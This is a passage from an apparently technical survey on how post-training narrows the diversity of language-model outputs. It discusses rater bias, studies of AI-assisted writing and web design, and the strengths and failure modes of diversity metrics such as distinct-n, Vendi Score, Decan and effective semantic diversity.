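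Suppose a base model tells the scarecrow joke 10 per cent of the time and each of ninety other jokes 1 per cent of the time, and all of them are equally funny. Its effective number of jokes is about 53. If γ is 2, the scarecrow joke's share rises to 53 per cent and the effective number falls to 3.6.

Whether γ gets that high depends on the KL coefficient β and the length of the text. Length matters because the estimates of α use the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For a 20-token joke, an α of 0.57 must therefore be divided by 20, which gives about 0.03. With β at 0.1, γ is then about 1.3, and the scarecrow joke's share of the output rises only from 10 to 18 per cent. A mild bias can produce a severe collapse, but only if the penalty is weak. With β at 0.01, γ is about 3.9 and the joke takes up 99 per cent of the output.

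In this account, each choice the raters make between two good answers is defensible, so someone who checked the choices one at a time would see nothing wrong. The outputs become less diverse because the raters lean slightly in the same direction across thousands of choices, and training amplifies that lean.

### Answers on which people disagree

Averaging people's ratings also hides differences of taste. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Artificial Hivemind* with Infinity-Chat, a collection of 26,000 open-ended requests from real users, each with many reasonable answers. Twenty-five people independently judged each of 1,250 items, either rating one answer or choosing between two, for a total of 31,250 judgements. With that many judges per item, a researcher can distinguish an answer that everybody finds passable from one that half love and half dislike, even if both have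 the same average rating.

Jiang and colleagues compared these human ratings with the scores that language models, reward models and LLM judges gave to the same answers. The automatic scores matched the human ratings less well on answers that people disagreed about because of personal taste, even though those answers were of similar overall quality.

Even a very good scorer would show some of that mismatch. If several answers are about equally good, their average human ratings differ partly by chance, and no scorer can predict chance differences. The result still matters for diversity because variety is most useful for requests with many good answers. If a reward model scores one of those answers higher for no good reason, training will favour it, whether the error comes from typicality bias or noise.

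A more accurate reward model would not solve the problem, because training can turn a modest majority into near-unanimity. Suppose 15 of 25 people prefer answer *a* and 10 prefer answer *b*. Reward models usually learn scores whose difference equals the logarithm of the odds that one answer is preferred to the other, so an accurate one would score *a* higher by log(15/10), or about 0.41. If the reference model gives the two answers equally often and β is 0.1, a model trained to the optimum would favour *a* by odds of 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, and choose it 98 per cent of the time. It would keep the 60–40 split only if β were 1. Zhang and colleagues credit Xiao and colleagues (2024) with showing that KL-regularised training tends to amplify majority preferences in this way.

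### Writers and website builders

People who work with a model are also judges of single outputs, since each of them normally sees only their own result. In *Generative AI Enhances Individual Creativity but Reduces the Collective Diversity of Novel Content*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) ran controlled experiments in which some writers had access to story ideas from a language model. Access to the ideas made individual stories more novel and more useful, and the least creative writers gained the most. It also made the stories more similar to one another. In *One Tool, One Taste?*, Boussioux, Zhao and Cho (2026) explain the similarity by anchoring, meaning that writers stayed close to the model's suggestions.

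This result concerns a group of people using a model rather than repeated samples from one model, and each writer's own ideas and choices add variety that the model did not supply. When people use the model also seems to matter. According to a synthesis that Boussioux and colleagues describe, stories and other work become more alike when people use AI to come up with ideas, but largely keep their variety when people have the ideas first and use AI to refine them.

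In their own study, Boussioux and colleagues examined a case where the model does nearly all of the building. As a graded assignment, graduate students each built a promotional website for a real business by describing what they wanted in plain language. The course strongly recommended a tool called Lovable but allowed others. No two students chose the same business, and the marking scheme rewarded original designs that avoided a generic AI look. The researchers analysed 73 of the sites, surveyed 58 of their builders, and examined recordings of nine building sessions in which students thought aloud.

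The researchers used an image model to convert a screenshot of each homepage into a list of numbers, then scored the similarity of all 2,628 pairs out of 100. The average pair scored 22.8, but a typical site's closest match scored 49, and 14 of the 73 sites had a match above 70. Two IT consultancy sites by different students scored 86. The effective number of designs, measured by the Vendi Score, was 12. Boussioux and colleagues compare this with their effective number of business types, 21.6, and conclude that the designs were much less varied than the businesses. The two figures are not really comparable, because the business figure treats any two types as wholly different, while the Vendi Score accounts for partial resemblance and so tends to be lower.

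The study also has no comparison group of similar sites built without AI, so its measurements show how concentrated the designs were but not how much of that concentration came from the AI tools. Small-business websites had grown more alike long before such tools existed, and these students shared a teacher, lectures and an assignment.

The recordings are more informative about how single-output judging works. The tool returned one finished design for each request, with no alternatives. In eight hours of recordings, the nine builders voiced 440 verdicts on what the tool had made, often in words such as "good", "cool" or "cute". They most often commented on whether something worked (185 verdicts) or how it looked (154). Fit with the business came up 64 times and originality only 15 times, or 3.4 per cent. Builders typically voiced a first verdict 67 seconds after sending a request, having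 spent most of that time waiting for the design to appear. For 14 of 54 requests, the builder carried on without voicing a verdict.

These counts are provisional because an AI model coded the recordings and the researchers had not finished checking its work. Builders may also have thought about originality without mentioning it. Even so, the builders had an explicit incentive to avoid generic designs, and 48 of the 78 written reflections from the class discuss originality, distinctiveness or the generic look of AI output. They cared about the issue but had no collection of other students' sites to look at when they decided whether a design was good enough.

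Students showed their sites to business owners and prospective customers. In the 65 sessions for which Boussioux and colleagues have records, nobody asked for a site to look less like other sites. Owners wanted correct opening hours and working links, and customers wanted the sites to be easier to use.

In the survey, builders rated the quality of their sites at 6.1 out of 7 on average. These ratings correlated at 0.13 with how much a site differed from the rest (95 per cent confidence interval −0.14 to 0.37), and satisfaction with the AI correlated at 0.00 with the same measure. The sample is too small to exclude a weak relationship, but builders of unusual sites did not rate their work noticeably higher than builders of common ones did. Boussioux and colleagues say that students strongly believed they had been original, but their survey had no question about this. Students who praised their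 own originality in a graded reflection had an obvious reason to do so.

Boussioux and colleagues cite research on product design by Landwehr and colleagues, who found that people prefer typical designs at first but come to like unusual ones more after repeated exposure. If the same is true of text, a rater who reads an answer once judges it under the conditions that most favour typical answers. Someone who uses a model every day sees the phrases and plots it often repeats, and might judge the same answer differently.

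### Judging the same outputs apart and together

Zhang and colleagues came close to comparing the two kinds of judgement directly. They asked language models for poems, stories and jokes in several ways. Ordinarily, they requested one piece at a time. In verbalized sampling, as they call it, they requested five at once, each with an estimate of its probability. An LLM judge scored the quality of single pieces, and people rated pairs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar). For each type of writing, 30 raters assessed 90 pairs.

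People easily saw sameness when two outputs were side by side. Pairs of jokes from ordinary requests averaged 1.83 for diversity, compared with 3.01 for verbalized sampling, and raters agreed closely. Some of the repetition was obvious, since five requests for a joke about cars had all produced the same one about a flat tyre and a fork in the road. Pairs of poems averaged 1.90 with ordinary requests and 2.39 with verbalized sampling, though raters agreed less about them. The LLM judge, which saw the poems one at a time, gave the two methods broadly similar scores for quality.

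We would expect that contrast if single-output scores miss differences in variety, but the judges differed as well as the method. A language model scored quality, while people scored similarity. Because these are different questions, the comparison can't show whether the people would have changed their minds about which method was better. Hashimoto and colleagues' crowdworkers rated only single sentences.

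A direct test would have the same people judge the same outputs both ways. Researchers could take two generators whose outputs have equal average ratings, one varied and one repetitive. Raters would first score outputs from both one at a time, in random order, without knowing which generator each came from. They would then see each generator's outputs as a set and say which generator they would rather use, and for what. A second group would see the sets first, to check whether the order affected the answers.

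We already know from the linearity argument what the average of the single ratings can record. The experiment would measure how much people care about the difference in variety once they can see it. If most raters chose the varied generator, the single ratings would have missed something the raters valued. If they had no preference, or preferred the repetitive generator for some purposes, the loss of variety would be real but would not matter to them for those uses.

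The sets would also have to be large, because small ones would reveal a severe collapse but, as in the birthday test, could easily miss a milder one. Boussioux and colleagues suggest a related experiment in which the tool would make website builders compare a design with others before accepting it.

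## Measures that compare a generator's outputs with one another

Researchers calculate diversity with formulas because there are too many pairs of answers for anyone to read, but each formula misses some kinds of similarity. Karouzos and colleagues tested 13 models on 15 tasks, and for most tasks they drew 16 answers from each model to each of several hundred prompts. The 16 answers from one model to a single prompt form 120 pairs.

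A small example shows how the formulas differ. Suppose four people ask a chatbot for a joke. Three get the scarecrow joke, word for word, and the fourth gets one about a flat tyre. Assume that each joke has 20 words, with no word repeated within a joke or shared between the two. The set contains two different jokes, and three of its six pairs of outputs differ.

### Repeated wording

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words, and distinct-n is the number of different n-grams in a set of outputs divided by the total number of n-grams. The four jokes contain 80 words, 40 of them different, so distinct-1 is 0.5. It would also be 0.5 if the chatbot had told each of the two jokes twice, because distinct-n doesn't depend on how the repeats are distributed. A more serious weakness is that distinct-n doesn't detect paraphrases. If the chatbot told the scarecrow joke four times without repeating a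 word, distinct-1 would be 1, its maximum.

Distinct-n also falls as the outputs get longer, because any writer soon reuses common words. Expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams (EAD) correct for length by dividing by the number of different n-grams that random drawing would produce:

EAD = U / (V × [1 − (1 − 1/V)^T])

U is the number of different n-grams, T is the total number and V is the size of the vocabulary. One random draw misses a given word with probability 1 − 1/V, and T draws all miss it with probability (1 − 1/V)^T, so the denominator is the expected number of different words in T draws. If V is 50,000, 80 draws give 79.9 different words on average, and the four jokes still score 0.50. The correction matters for long texts, because 50,000 draws give only about 31,600 different words on average. A set of that length with 20,000 different words therefore scores 0.63 instead of 0.40.

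EAD assumes that all words are equally likely, which is never true of real text. In the version that Karouzos and colleagues give, V is also the same for five-word phrases as for single tokens, although there are far more possible phrases. A long, varied set of outputs can therefore score above 1, so they cap the score at 1. Distinct-n and EAD both pool all outputs, so a model that repeats one sentence within each answer scores low even if its answers differ from one another. This may be one reason EAD can rise after post-training while answers become more alike in meaning.

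Self-BLEU adapts a score from machine translation. BLEU measures what share of a text's n-grams also appear in one or more reference texts:

BLEU = b × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

where p₁ is the share of matching single words, p₂ the share of matching two-word phrases and so on, and b is a penalty for texts that are too short. For self-BLEU, researchers take each output in turn, use all the others as references and average the results, so a high score means low diversity. Each scarecrow joke has an exact copy among its references and scores 1. The tyre joke scores 0, and the average is 0.75.

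If the chatbot had told each joke twice, self-BLEU would be 1 because every joke would have an exact copy. Four identical jokes would get the same score, and so would fifty different jokes told twice each. Comparing outputs in pairs avoids this problem. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, calculate BLEU between two responses in both directions and average the two scores.

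Researchers can also run the joined outputs through a compression program such as gzip and divide the original size by the compressed size. Gzip replaces a repeated string with a short pointer to an earlier occurrence, so the two extra scarecrow jokes take up almost no space, and the ratio is about twice what four different jokes would give. Paraphrases again count as new text. Gzip looks back only 32 kilobytes, so in a large set it treats copies farther apart than that as new, and the result can depend on the order of the outputs.

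### Similar meaning

To compare meaning, researchers use an embedding model, which converts each text into a long list of numbers. Texts with related meanings get lists that point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two lists is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated. With K outputs, the mean pairwise distance is

D = 1 − [2 / (K(K − 1))] × Σ cos(eᵢ, eⱼ)

where eᵢ is the list for output i and the sum runs over all pairs. If the two jokes are wholly unrelated, three pairs have a distance of 0 and three have a distance of 1, so D is 0.5.

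An average over pairs doesn't show how the outputs group together. Four different jokes with a cosine similarity of 0.5 between every pair also have a D of 0.5, but a user would hear four jokes instead of two.

Embedding models mostly learn to match texts by topic, and answers to the same prompt nearly always share a topic. Qiu and colleagues give an example in which two models explain what a linear graph is in mathematics. One correctly says that the two end points each have a single neighbour, while the other says that every point has two, which would make a loop and contradicts its own example. The answers also differ greatly in length and layout. Their embedding similarity is 0.852, but people rated them 2 out of 5 for overall similarity and 3 out of 5 for similarity of meaning.

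A contradiction score can register a disagreement of that kind. It uses a natural language inference classifier, a model that estimates whether one statement follows from another (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither. For each pair of outputs, Karouzos and colleagues calculate

s = P(entailment) − P(contradiction)

in both directions and average the two. The diversity score is 1 minus the mean of s over all pairs. It is 0 if all outputs imply one another, 1 if they are unrelated and up to 2 if they conflict. The four jokes score 0.5.

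Agreement and disagreement can cancel out. If three answers say that cats make better pets than dogs and one says the opposite, three pairs have an s of 1 and three have an s of −1. The mean is 0 and the diversity score is 1, the same as for four unrelated remarks. The score can also depend on the order of sentences. Because the classifier was trained on single sentences, Karouzos and colleagues compare the first sentence of one output with the first sentence of another, then the second with the second. Two answers that make the same points in a different order may therefore count as unrelated.

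The contradiction score also counts mistakes as diversity. When Karouzos and colleagues made Olmo 3 Think answer school mathematics problems without writing out its reasoning, the score rose from 0.70 to 0.87 while its embedding distance barely changed. They attribute the rise to a greater variety of wrong answers. On contested political and moral questions, they could not tell whether a high score meant that a model expressed several views or was incoherent.

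### Effective numbers and counts of answers

The Vendi Score turns a table of similarities into an effective number of outputs. The table has a row and a column for each of the K outputs. Dividing every entry by K gives a matrix whose eigenvalues λ₁, …, λ_K add up to one, and the score is

VS = exp(−Σ λᵢ × log λᵢ)

The eigenvalues describe how the set divides into independent kinds of output. When outputs are either identical or wholly different, each group of identical outputs has one eigenvalue equal to its share of the set, and the other eigenvalues are zero. The nonzero eigenvalues for the four jokes are 3/4 and 1/4, so the entropy is 0.562 and the Vendi Score is about 1.75. The four half-similar jokes score 2.93, so the Vendi Score distinguishes the two sets even though their mean distance is the same.

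An older measure from ecology also gives 1.75 here. Gallego, Vani and colleagues (2020), in *GAIT*, introduced it to machine learning as an entropy that accounts for similarity. If pᵢ is the share of output i and zᵢ is its average similarity to an output drawn at random from the set, the effective number is

exp(−Σ pᵢ × log zᵢ)

Gallego and colleagues note that merging identical items and adding up their shares leaves their measure unchanged, which makes it suitable for counting. They also show that accounting for similarity changes which distribution is the most diverse. For three items, two of them nearly alike, ordinary entropy is highest when each item has a third of the total, but their measure is highest when the two similar items have about 27 per cent each and the third has 45 per cent.

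The two formulas disagree when outputs are only partly similar. If an embedding model gives the scarecrow and tyre jokes a cosine of 0.6, perhaps because both are short puns, the Vendi Score of the four jokes is 1.50 and the ecological measure is 1.18. If the cosine is 0.9, the Vendi Score drops to 1.17. An effective number of 1.5 can therefore describe very different sets, depending on the formula and the embedding model.

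The *NoveltyBench* benchmark counts distinct answers instead. It uses a classifier trained to decide whether two answers are functionally equivalent, meaning that they would serve a user in the same way. It sorts k answers into groups this way and reports the number of groups, which is 2 for the four jokes. This count is easy to understand but ignores how many answers are in each group, so 99 scarecrow jokes and one tyre joke also make 2.

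The classifier makes errors too. Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026), in *I've Seen How This Goes*, put its accuracy at 79 per cent and point out that agreement with its labels may only show that two models agree. If it compared every pair among ten answers, it would misjudge about nine of the 45. Functional equivalence can also fail to produce clean groups, because one answer may be close enough to a second, and the second to a third, when the first and third clearly differ.

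### Predicting the next answer

Khoriaty and colleagues propose a measure called Decan. They show a base model several responses to the same prompt and record how well it predicts the next one. If the responses repeat one another, earlier ones make later ones easier to predict. Decan needs no embedding model or trained classifier. It resembles the gzip ratio, because a good predictor of text can also serve as a good compressor, but a language model can also detect paraphrase, shared style or a common template.

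For the k-th response rₖ, the surprise per byte is

aₖ = −log₂ θ(rₖ | prompt, r₁, …, rₖ₋₁) / (bytes in rₖ)

where θ is the base model's probability. Khoriaty and colleagues average this over many random orders of the responses and take the last value, aₙ. Random characters would also be hard to predict, so they multiply by a coherence term, C = 2^(−h), where h is the average surprise per byte when the model predicts each response from the prompt alone. The result is

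Decan = C × aₙ

For the four jokes, suppose the base model needs 1 bit per byte for a joke that has not yet appeared and almost nothing for an exact repeat. Then C is 0.5. The tyre joke comes last in a quarter of the orders and needs 1 bit per byte there. In the other orders, a scarecrow joke comes last and needs almost nothing because two copies precede it. So a₄ is about 0.25 and Decan is about 0.125, compared with 0.5 for four different jokes.

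If the chatbot tells each joke twice, the last joke always has a copy before it and Decan falls to zero. Most of the other measures rate that set as equally or more diverse than the original one:

| Measure | Three the same, one different | Each of two jokes twice | Four different jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct-1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Self-BLEU (higher means more alike) | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
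| Mean pairwise distance | 0.50 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Vendi Score | 1.75 | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| Number of different answers | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Decan, idealised | 0.125 | 0.00 | 0.50 |

Khoriaty and colleagues met a similar problem in practice. They expected a set of ten coherent responses of three kinds to score well, but with Qwen2.5-3B as the base model it scored 0.19, below the 0.29 for an incoherent set with several kinds of response. With GPT-2, an older and weaker model, the coherent set scored higher, as expected, at 0.26 against 0.19. They explain that the tenth response is predictable to a model that recognises the three kinds, and they recommend reporting the whole sequence a₁, …, aₙ in such cases. A sequence that drops at once to a low level suggests one repeated answer, while a slow decline suggests several.

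Decan also depends on how unusual the language is. If no response helps to predict another, aₙ equals h and the score is h × 2^(−h). The score is then 0.41 when h is 0.65 bits per byte and 0.53 when h is 1.44, even though neither set of responses contains any repetition. Khoriaty and colleagues call the product a pragmatic choice and do not claim to derive it from theory.

### How the protocol changes the result

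Most of these scores depend on the number of samples. The expected mean pairwise distance is the same for five outputs as for fifty, but self-BLEU tends to rise as outputs are added, and a Vendi Score cannot exceed the number of outputs. For example, suppose joke generator A has 100 equally likely jokes and generator B has three. If any two jokes are treated as either identical or completely different, a Vendi Score from 16 draws averages between 14 and 15 for A and about 2.8 for B. A has 33 times as many jokes as B, but its score is only about five times as high. A small sample therefore understates the difference between a varied model and a narrow one. Karouzos and colleagues drew 16 answers per prompt, Khoriaty and colleagues ten, and Qiu and colleagues at least 30, so their figures aren't directly comparable.

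Sampling temperature has too small an effect to explain the largest differences in diversity. Karouzos and colleagues sampled every model at a temperature of 0.6, although the developers recommend 1.0 for the Olmo 3 base model. In that model, sampling at 0.6 instead of 1.0 reduced EAD by 18 per cent on average, embedding distance by 11 per cent, the Vendi Score by 10 per cent and the contradiction score by 3 per cent. The first stage of Think's post-training reduced embedding distance by 62 per cent, much more than the lower temperature did.

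The comparison doesn't isolate temperature, however, because the two settings also differed in top-p, a rule that keeps only the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to p. Top-p was 0.7 at the higher temperature and 0.95 at the lower one, and a higher top-p allows more tokens. The two changes partly offset each other, which may be why embedding distance rose by 10 per cent on one set of news summaries when the temperature fell.

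Post-training often changes the length of answers, which can distort a comparison. Words become easier to predict as a text goes on, so longer answers have a lower average surprise per byte. Khoriaty and colleagues therefore cut all answers to a prompt to the same number of bytes before scoring them. They had to drop 111 of the 300 prompts because at least one answer to each was too short.

Karouzos and colleagues argue that length doesn't explain their results. In their study, answers to school mathematics problems and to trick questions both average about 140 words, but have mean embedding distances of 0.13 and 0.26. That comparison between tasks doesn't rule out an effect of length when two models answer the same question. Their embedding model, all-mpnet-base-v2, discards everything after 384 word pieces by default. The stories in their study average about 700 words, so unless they changed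 that setting, the embedding distance for stories reflects at most the first half of each story.

The two studies even disagree about whether EAD falls during post-training. Khoriaty and colleagues found that EAD and embedding distance both fell for OLMo 2, while the other study found that EAD stayed level or rose on many tasks for Olmo 3. The studies differed in model generation, temperature and answer length, and neither shows which of these differences explains the disagreement.

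The choice of similarity measure can have a larger effect than any of these settings. Karouzos and colleagues compared the base model and the final Instruct model on MBPP, a collection of short Python tasks, using only programs that passed their tests. The mean distance between Instruct's programs was 30 per cent of the base model's with a general-purpose embedding model, 38 per cent with an embedding model trained on code, and 75 per cent with a structural measure based on how many pieces of syntax two programs share. On HumanEval, another set of programming tasks, the structural measure showed no loss of diversity among correct programs.

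Raw scores also need a reference point. Qiu and colleagues collected answers from 18 models to 279 open-ended questions and averaged the distance between repeated answers by the same model. For the same answers, the average was 0.10 with an embedding model and 0.84 with BLEU. Because these two scores are not directly comparable, they also scored random pairs of answers drawn from all questions and models, which averaged 0.90 and 0.99 respectively. Repeated answers were therefore about a ninth as far apart as random pairs in topic and general meaning, and more than four-fifths as far apart in wording.

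Most of the 0.90 distance between those random pairs must come from the change of question. With the embedding model, answers to the same question averaged only 0.10 apart when they came from one model and 0.18 when they came from two. An evaluator who asks a model 100 different questions, once each, and averages over all pairs will therefore find a large distance even if the model has only one answer to each question. To measure per-prompt diversity, researchers have to sample several answers to each prompt, calculate the score for each prompt separately, and then average the scores.

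Another difficulty is that base models often do not answer a bare question. Khoriaty and colleagues gave the base model the plain prompt and gave the assistants the same prompt in their usual chat format. Qiu and colleagues first showed the base model three worked examples, with and without formatting such as lists. They treated the base model only as a reference, because examples in the prompt shape the answers.

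### Tests of the measures

Tevet and Berant built the standard test of these measures in 2021, before current chatbots existed. In its main part, as Khoriaty and colleagues describe it, crowdworkers wrote five different continuations of a text, which form a set with high content diversity. They then chose one continuation and paraphrased it five times, which gives a set with low content diversity. A good measure should tell the two kinds of set apart, and random guessing would be right half the time. In another part, a language model wrote sets at various temperatures, and measures are judged by how closely they track the temperature.

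Each range in this table covers three writing tasks: completing a prompt, replying in a conversation and ending a story. The embedding measure uses Sentence-BERT, an embedding model for sentences.

| Measure | Accuracy on human-written sets | Accuracy on a harder subset | Correlation with temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding similarity | 0.83–0.90 | 0.76–0.85 | 0.65–0.80 |
| Decan | 0.72–0.85 | 0.63–0.79 | 0.76–0.85 |
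| Distinct-n | 0.74–0.75 | 0.51 | 0.76–0.92 |

Embedding similarity is the best measure on the benchmark's human-written sets and usually the worst on its temperature test, where distinct-n does well. Testing with temperature therefore favors measures that detect varied wording, and researchers could reach opposite conclusions about which measure to use depending on which part of the benchmark they chose.

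On the harder subset, distinct-n does no better than chance. Its correlation with the labels is −0.002 or −0.003 on all three tasks. These values are so close to zero that the subset was probably selected to make word counts useless. The result shows that content can vary independently of word counts, but not how often that happens in ordinary text.

Khoriaty and colleagues stress that Decan comes close to the embedding measure on its best task, but on the full human-written sets it also trails distinct-n on two of the three tasks. They chose its formula after seeing results on the whole benchmark, so even these figures may overstate its performance. They also found that the paraphrased endings tended to be dramatic and therefore hard for a base model to predict, which affects Decan in particular. They fixed the formula before testing it on OLMo 2, where Decan fell from 0.48 for the base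 model to 0.28 for the final assistant on one set of prompts.

Qiu and colleagues studied chatbot answers to open-ended requests. Repeated answers to the same question are not much like crowdworkers' paraphrases of a sentence. Eight people rated 90 pairs of answers, with three people rating each pair. They first rated overall similarity from 1 to 5. A day later, they separately rated similarity of meaning and similarity of form (layout, sentence structure and tone).

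The overall ratings correlated most strongly with meaning (0.71 after adjusting for form), but they also correlated with form (0.33 after adjusting for meaning). Embedding similarity between whole answers correlated at 0.42 with the ratings of meaning. Two measures of shared wording did at least as well: BLEU reached 0.54, and ROUGE-L, which uses the longest sequence of words common to both texts, reached 0.53. A method that compares answers sentence by sentence reached 0.61. It finds the closest match in the other answer for each sentence, averages these similarities in each direction and combines the two averages. It uses the same embedding model as the whole-answer comparison, so the improvement comes from comparing smaller pieces of text.

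Embedding similarity did not correlate significantly with the ratings of form (0.14). The best predictor of form was whether both answers used lists (0.59).

With only 90 pairs, a correlation of 0.42 could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.6. Qiu and colleagues also left out the pairs with the highest and lowest embedding similarity, which tends to weaken that similarity's correlation with other measures. Two annotators' ratings of the same pairs correlated at only 0.45 for meaning, compared with 0.69 for form. By a standard formula, even a perfect measure would correlate at only about 0.84 with the average of three such meaning ratings, so 0.61 is a stronger result than it seems. Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the disagreement about meaning, because annotators gave the top rating to identical answers in 46 of 48 checks and mostly repeated their own ratings when they saw a pair again.

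The choice of measure can reverse a trend. Qiu and colleagues compared models from five families released between 2024 and 2026. Different companies' models grew 10 per cent closer when measured by whole-answer embeddings but 10 per cent further apart when measured by sentence-level matching.

These tests all measure general similarity, but a particular use may depend on something more specific. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, a 2026 workshop paper on creative writing, reports that variety in stories' emotional arcs and types of opening collapses even in models trained with methods designed to preserve diversity. Developers had checked those methods with measures based on word counts and embeddings, and these scores can rise without any change in how stories begin or develop. If every story opened with a character waking up and ended in a reconciliation, for example, the names,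 settings and vocabulary could still differ enough to give high scores. The paper's preliminary explanation is that training exploits and amplifies preferences hidden in the reward, which suggests that a model can satisfy a diversity measure and still become repetitive in ways the measure does not cover.

### A minimum protocol

No study covered here follows all of the steps below, but each step has support from at least one of them.

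1. Draw at least 16 answers to each prompt, as Karouzos and colleagues did, or 30 like Qiu and colleagues. Use the same number for every model, and score each prompt separately before averaging.
2. Use the same temperature and top-p for all models, report both, and repeat part of the experiment at another setting. Karouzos and colleagues did this for their base model.
3. Remove written-out reasoning before scoring, as Karouzos and colleagues did, and discard irrelevant or incomplete answers, as Qiu and colleagues did.
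4. If the measure is sensitive to length, cut the answers to a common length and report the uncut results as well. Khoriaty and colleagues did both.
5. Combine a measure of wording with a measure of content, preferably one that compares sentences, given the ratings that Qiu and colleagues collected. Karouzos and colleagues warn that a Vendi Score and a mean distance calculated from the same embeddings do not confirm each other independently.
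6. Score random pairs of answers to different prompts as a reference, and estimate the margin of error by resampling prompts. Qiu and colleagues did both. Resampling pairs would understate the error, because each answer belongs to many pairs.
7. Fix the measure and the hypotheses before looking at the results, as Khoriaty and colleagues did for OLMo 2.
8. Ask at least three people to rate each of a sample of pairs, and include some identical pairs to check their attention, as Qiu and colleagues did. For creative work, also compare features that matter to readers, such as the openings and emotional arcs in *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*.

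## Measures that take quality and a reference into account

Random text scores very well on many diversity measures. Two strings of words drawn at random from a large dictionary will hardly ever share a phrase, so distinct-n will be close to 1 and self-BLEU close to 0. *Exploring Precision and Recall to assess the quality and diversity of LLMs* (Le Bronnec, Verine and colleagues, 2024) raises this objection to self-BLEU. Mistakes can also raise a diversity score, as they seem to have done when Olmo 3 Think answered mathematics problems without reasoning. The score can therefore fall when post-training has only removed mistakes.

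Some researchers measure variety only among outputs good enough to use. Others compare a generator's outputs with a reference, such as a collection of human writing.

### Variety among programs that work

Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, call the first approach effective semantic diversity. They tested it mainly on code, because running a program shows whether it works and what it does, without a human or an LLM judge.

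They took 108 problems from programming competitions and removed the question, leaving a description of the input, an example of it and a function for the model to complete. In one task the input is a series of records with four numbers each. The example numbers look like latitudes and longitudes, so a program could calculate the distance between two cities, but it could just as well sort the numbers or add them up. The scoring works as follows:

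1. Draw 32 programs from the model for each task.
2. Run each program on at least ten test inputs. It is valid if it produces an output every time without an error.
3. Treat two valid programs as the same if their outputs match on every test input, however different the code looks.
4. Calculate the share of all pairs in which both programs are valid and they behave differently.

If v is the share of programs that are valid and C is the chance that two valid programs behave identically, the expected score is

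v² × (1 − C)

The formula in the paper's main text also counts a valid program and a broken one as a differing pair. In the appendix, such pairs score zero, which fits the paper's stated aim better.

The standard for "valid" is low here. Because the question has been removed, no answer is wrong, and a function that returns the first number it receives passes. To test whether two programs are the same, Shypula and colleagues record the type of each output as well as its value, so programs that return the same numbers count as different if one returns a list and the other a tuple (a different kind of Python sequence). The test can also count different programs as the same, because a small set of test inputs can miss a difference that shows up only in unusual cases.

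### Higher scores after preference tuning

Shypula and colleagues compared four Llama base models, two from the Llama 2 generation and two from Llama 3.1, with models built on them through supervised fine-tuning, DPO or reinforcement learning, for 19 models in all. They gave each model every task with three kinds of prompt: with no worked examples, with two, and with two that described the program before its code.

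The base models were more varied than the preference-tuned ones when measured by embedding distance. But all three kinds of post-training scored above the base models on effective semantic diversity, and reinforcement learning scored well above supervised fine-tuning. The table gives the change from supervised fine-tuning to reinforcement learning as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. Values above 0.8 or below -0.8 are conventionally considered large.

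| Measure | All programs | Valid programs only |
|---|---|---|
| Share of programs that are valid | +3.19 | – |
| Effective semantic diversity | +2.49 | −3.12 |
| Variety of code structure | −2.43 | −0.28 |
| Variety of wording (EAD) | −1.20 | +0.08 |
| Embedding distance | −2.29 | −2.25 |

The comparison appears to rest on three pairs of models with three prompts each. The p-value for effective semantic diversity is 0.004 in both columns, the lowest the test can give for nine pairs. So the models trained with reinforcement learning scored higher in all nine cases when every program counted, and lower in all nine when only valid programs did. The nine cases are not independent, because they share models and tasks. DPO gave a smaller gain over supervised fine-tuning (0.39), which could be due to chance.

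Among valid programs, more behaved identically after reinforcement learning. Shypula and colleagues conclude that the increase in valid programs more than makes up for this repetition. The losses of variety in wording and code structure mostly disappear when broken programs are left out, which suggests that much of the lost variety was in code that didn't run.

The conclusion depends heavily on v being squared. Suppose 30 per cent of a base model's programs are valid and are divided evenly among 20 behaviours, while 90 per cent of a tuned model's are valid and are divided evenly among three. The base model scores 0.3² × 0.95, or about 0.086, and the tuned model scores 0.9² × 0.67, or 0.54. In 32 attempts, however, the base model's valid programs cover 7.7 different behaviours on average, and the tuned model's cover three. With 30 per cent validity, the base model could not score above 0.09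 however varied its programs were. The tuned model would score higher than that even if its valid programs had an effective number of behaviours of only 1.2.

Shypula and colleagues also define a simpler score, the number of different valid programs divided by the number of attempts, which would favour the base model in this example. They switched to comparing pairs because the simpler score falls towards zero as the sample grows. But the simpler score is more relevant to someone who can easily discard failures, such as a researcher who generates thousands of programs as training data and runs them all, while the pairwise score better fits a user who asks for two programs and needs both to work.

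### From code to stories

Shypula and colleagues repeated the comparison on stories, argumentative essays and brainstorming. A story can't be run, so GPT-4.1 mini rated the quality of each text and the similarity of sampled pairs, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The score for a pair is

quality of the first × quality of the second × (1 − similarity)

Quality again counts twice. Two entirely different stories, each rated 0.6 for quality, get a score of 0.36, the same as two stories each rated 0.95 whose similarity is 0.6.

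Post-trained models kept their advantage over base models on all three tasks, but the advantage of preference tuning over supervised fine-tuning was weaker. On the formula above, it was 0.62 standard deviations for creative writing and 0.49 for essays, compared with 0.77 for code. For brainstorming it was 0.15, too small to distinguish from chance, and it disappeared when the researchers used cut-off points for quality and difference instead of multiplying the ratings. Brainstorming is the task where a user most obviously wants many different ideas. The judge rated preference-tuned models' quality only slightly higher on this task, so quality did little to offset the greater similarity of their outputs.

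Code is also an unusually favourable case because base models fail at it so often. Shypula and colleagues note that programs are hard to extract from the surrounding text, especially with base models, so some of the failures may come from layout rather than broken programs. When a task has few failures to remove, v is already close to 1 and the score mostly reflects repetition. The code results therefore show that a gain in reliability can outweigh a loss of variety, but how often it does depends on the task and on how bad the base model was.

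### Precision and recall

Effective semantic diversity says nothing about what a model has left out. To measure that, an evaluator needs a reference distribution P to compare with the model's distribution Q. Precision and recall, which image researchers adapted from the evaluation of classifiers, separate the two ways in which Q can differ from P:

Precision = the probability that an output from Q is something P can produce

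Recall = the probability that an item from P is something Q can produce

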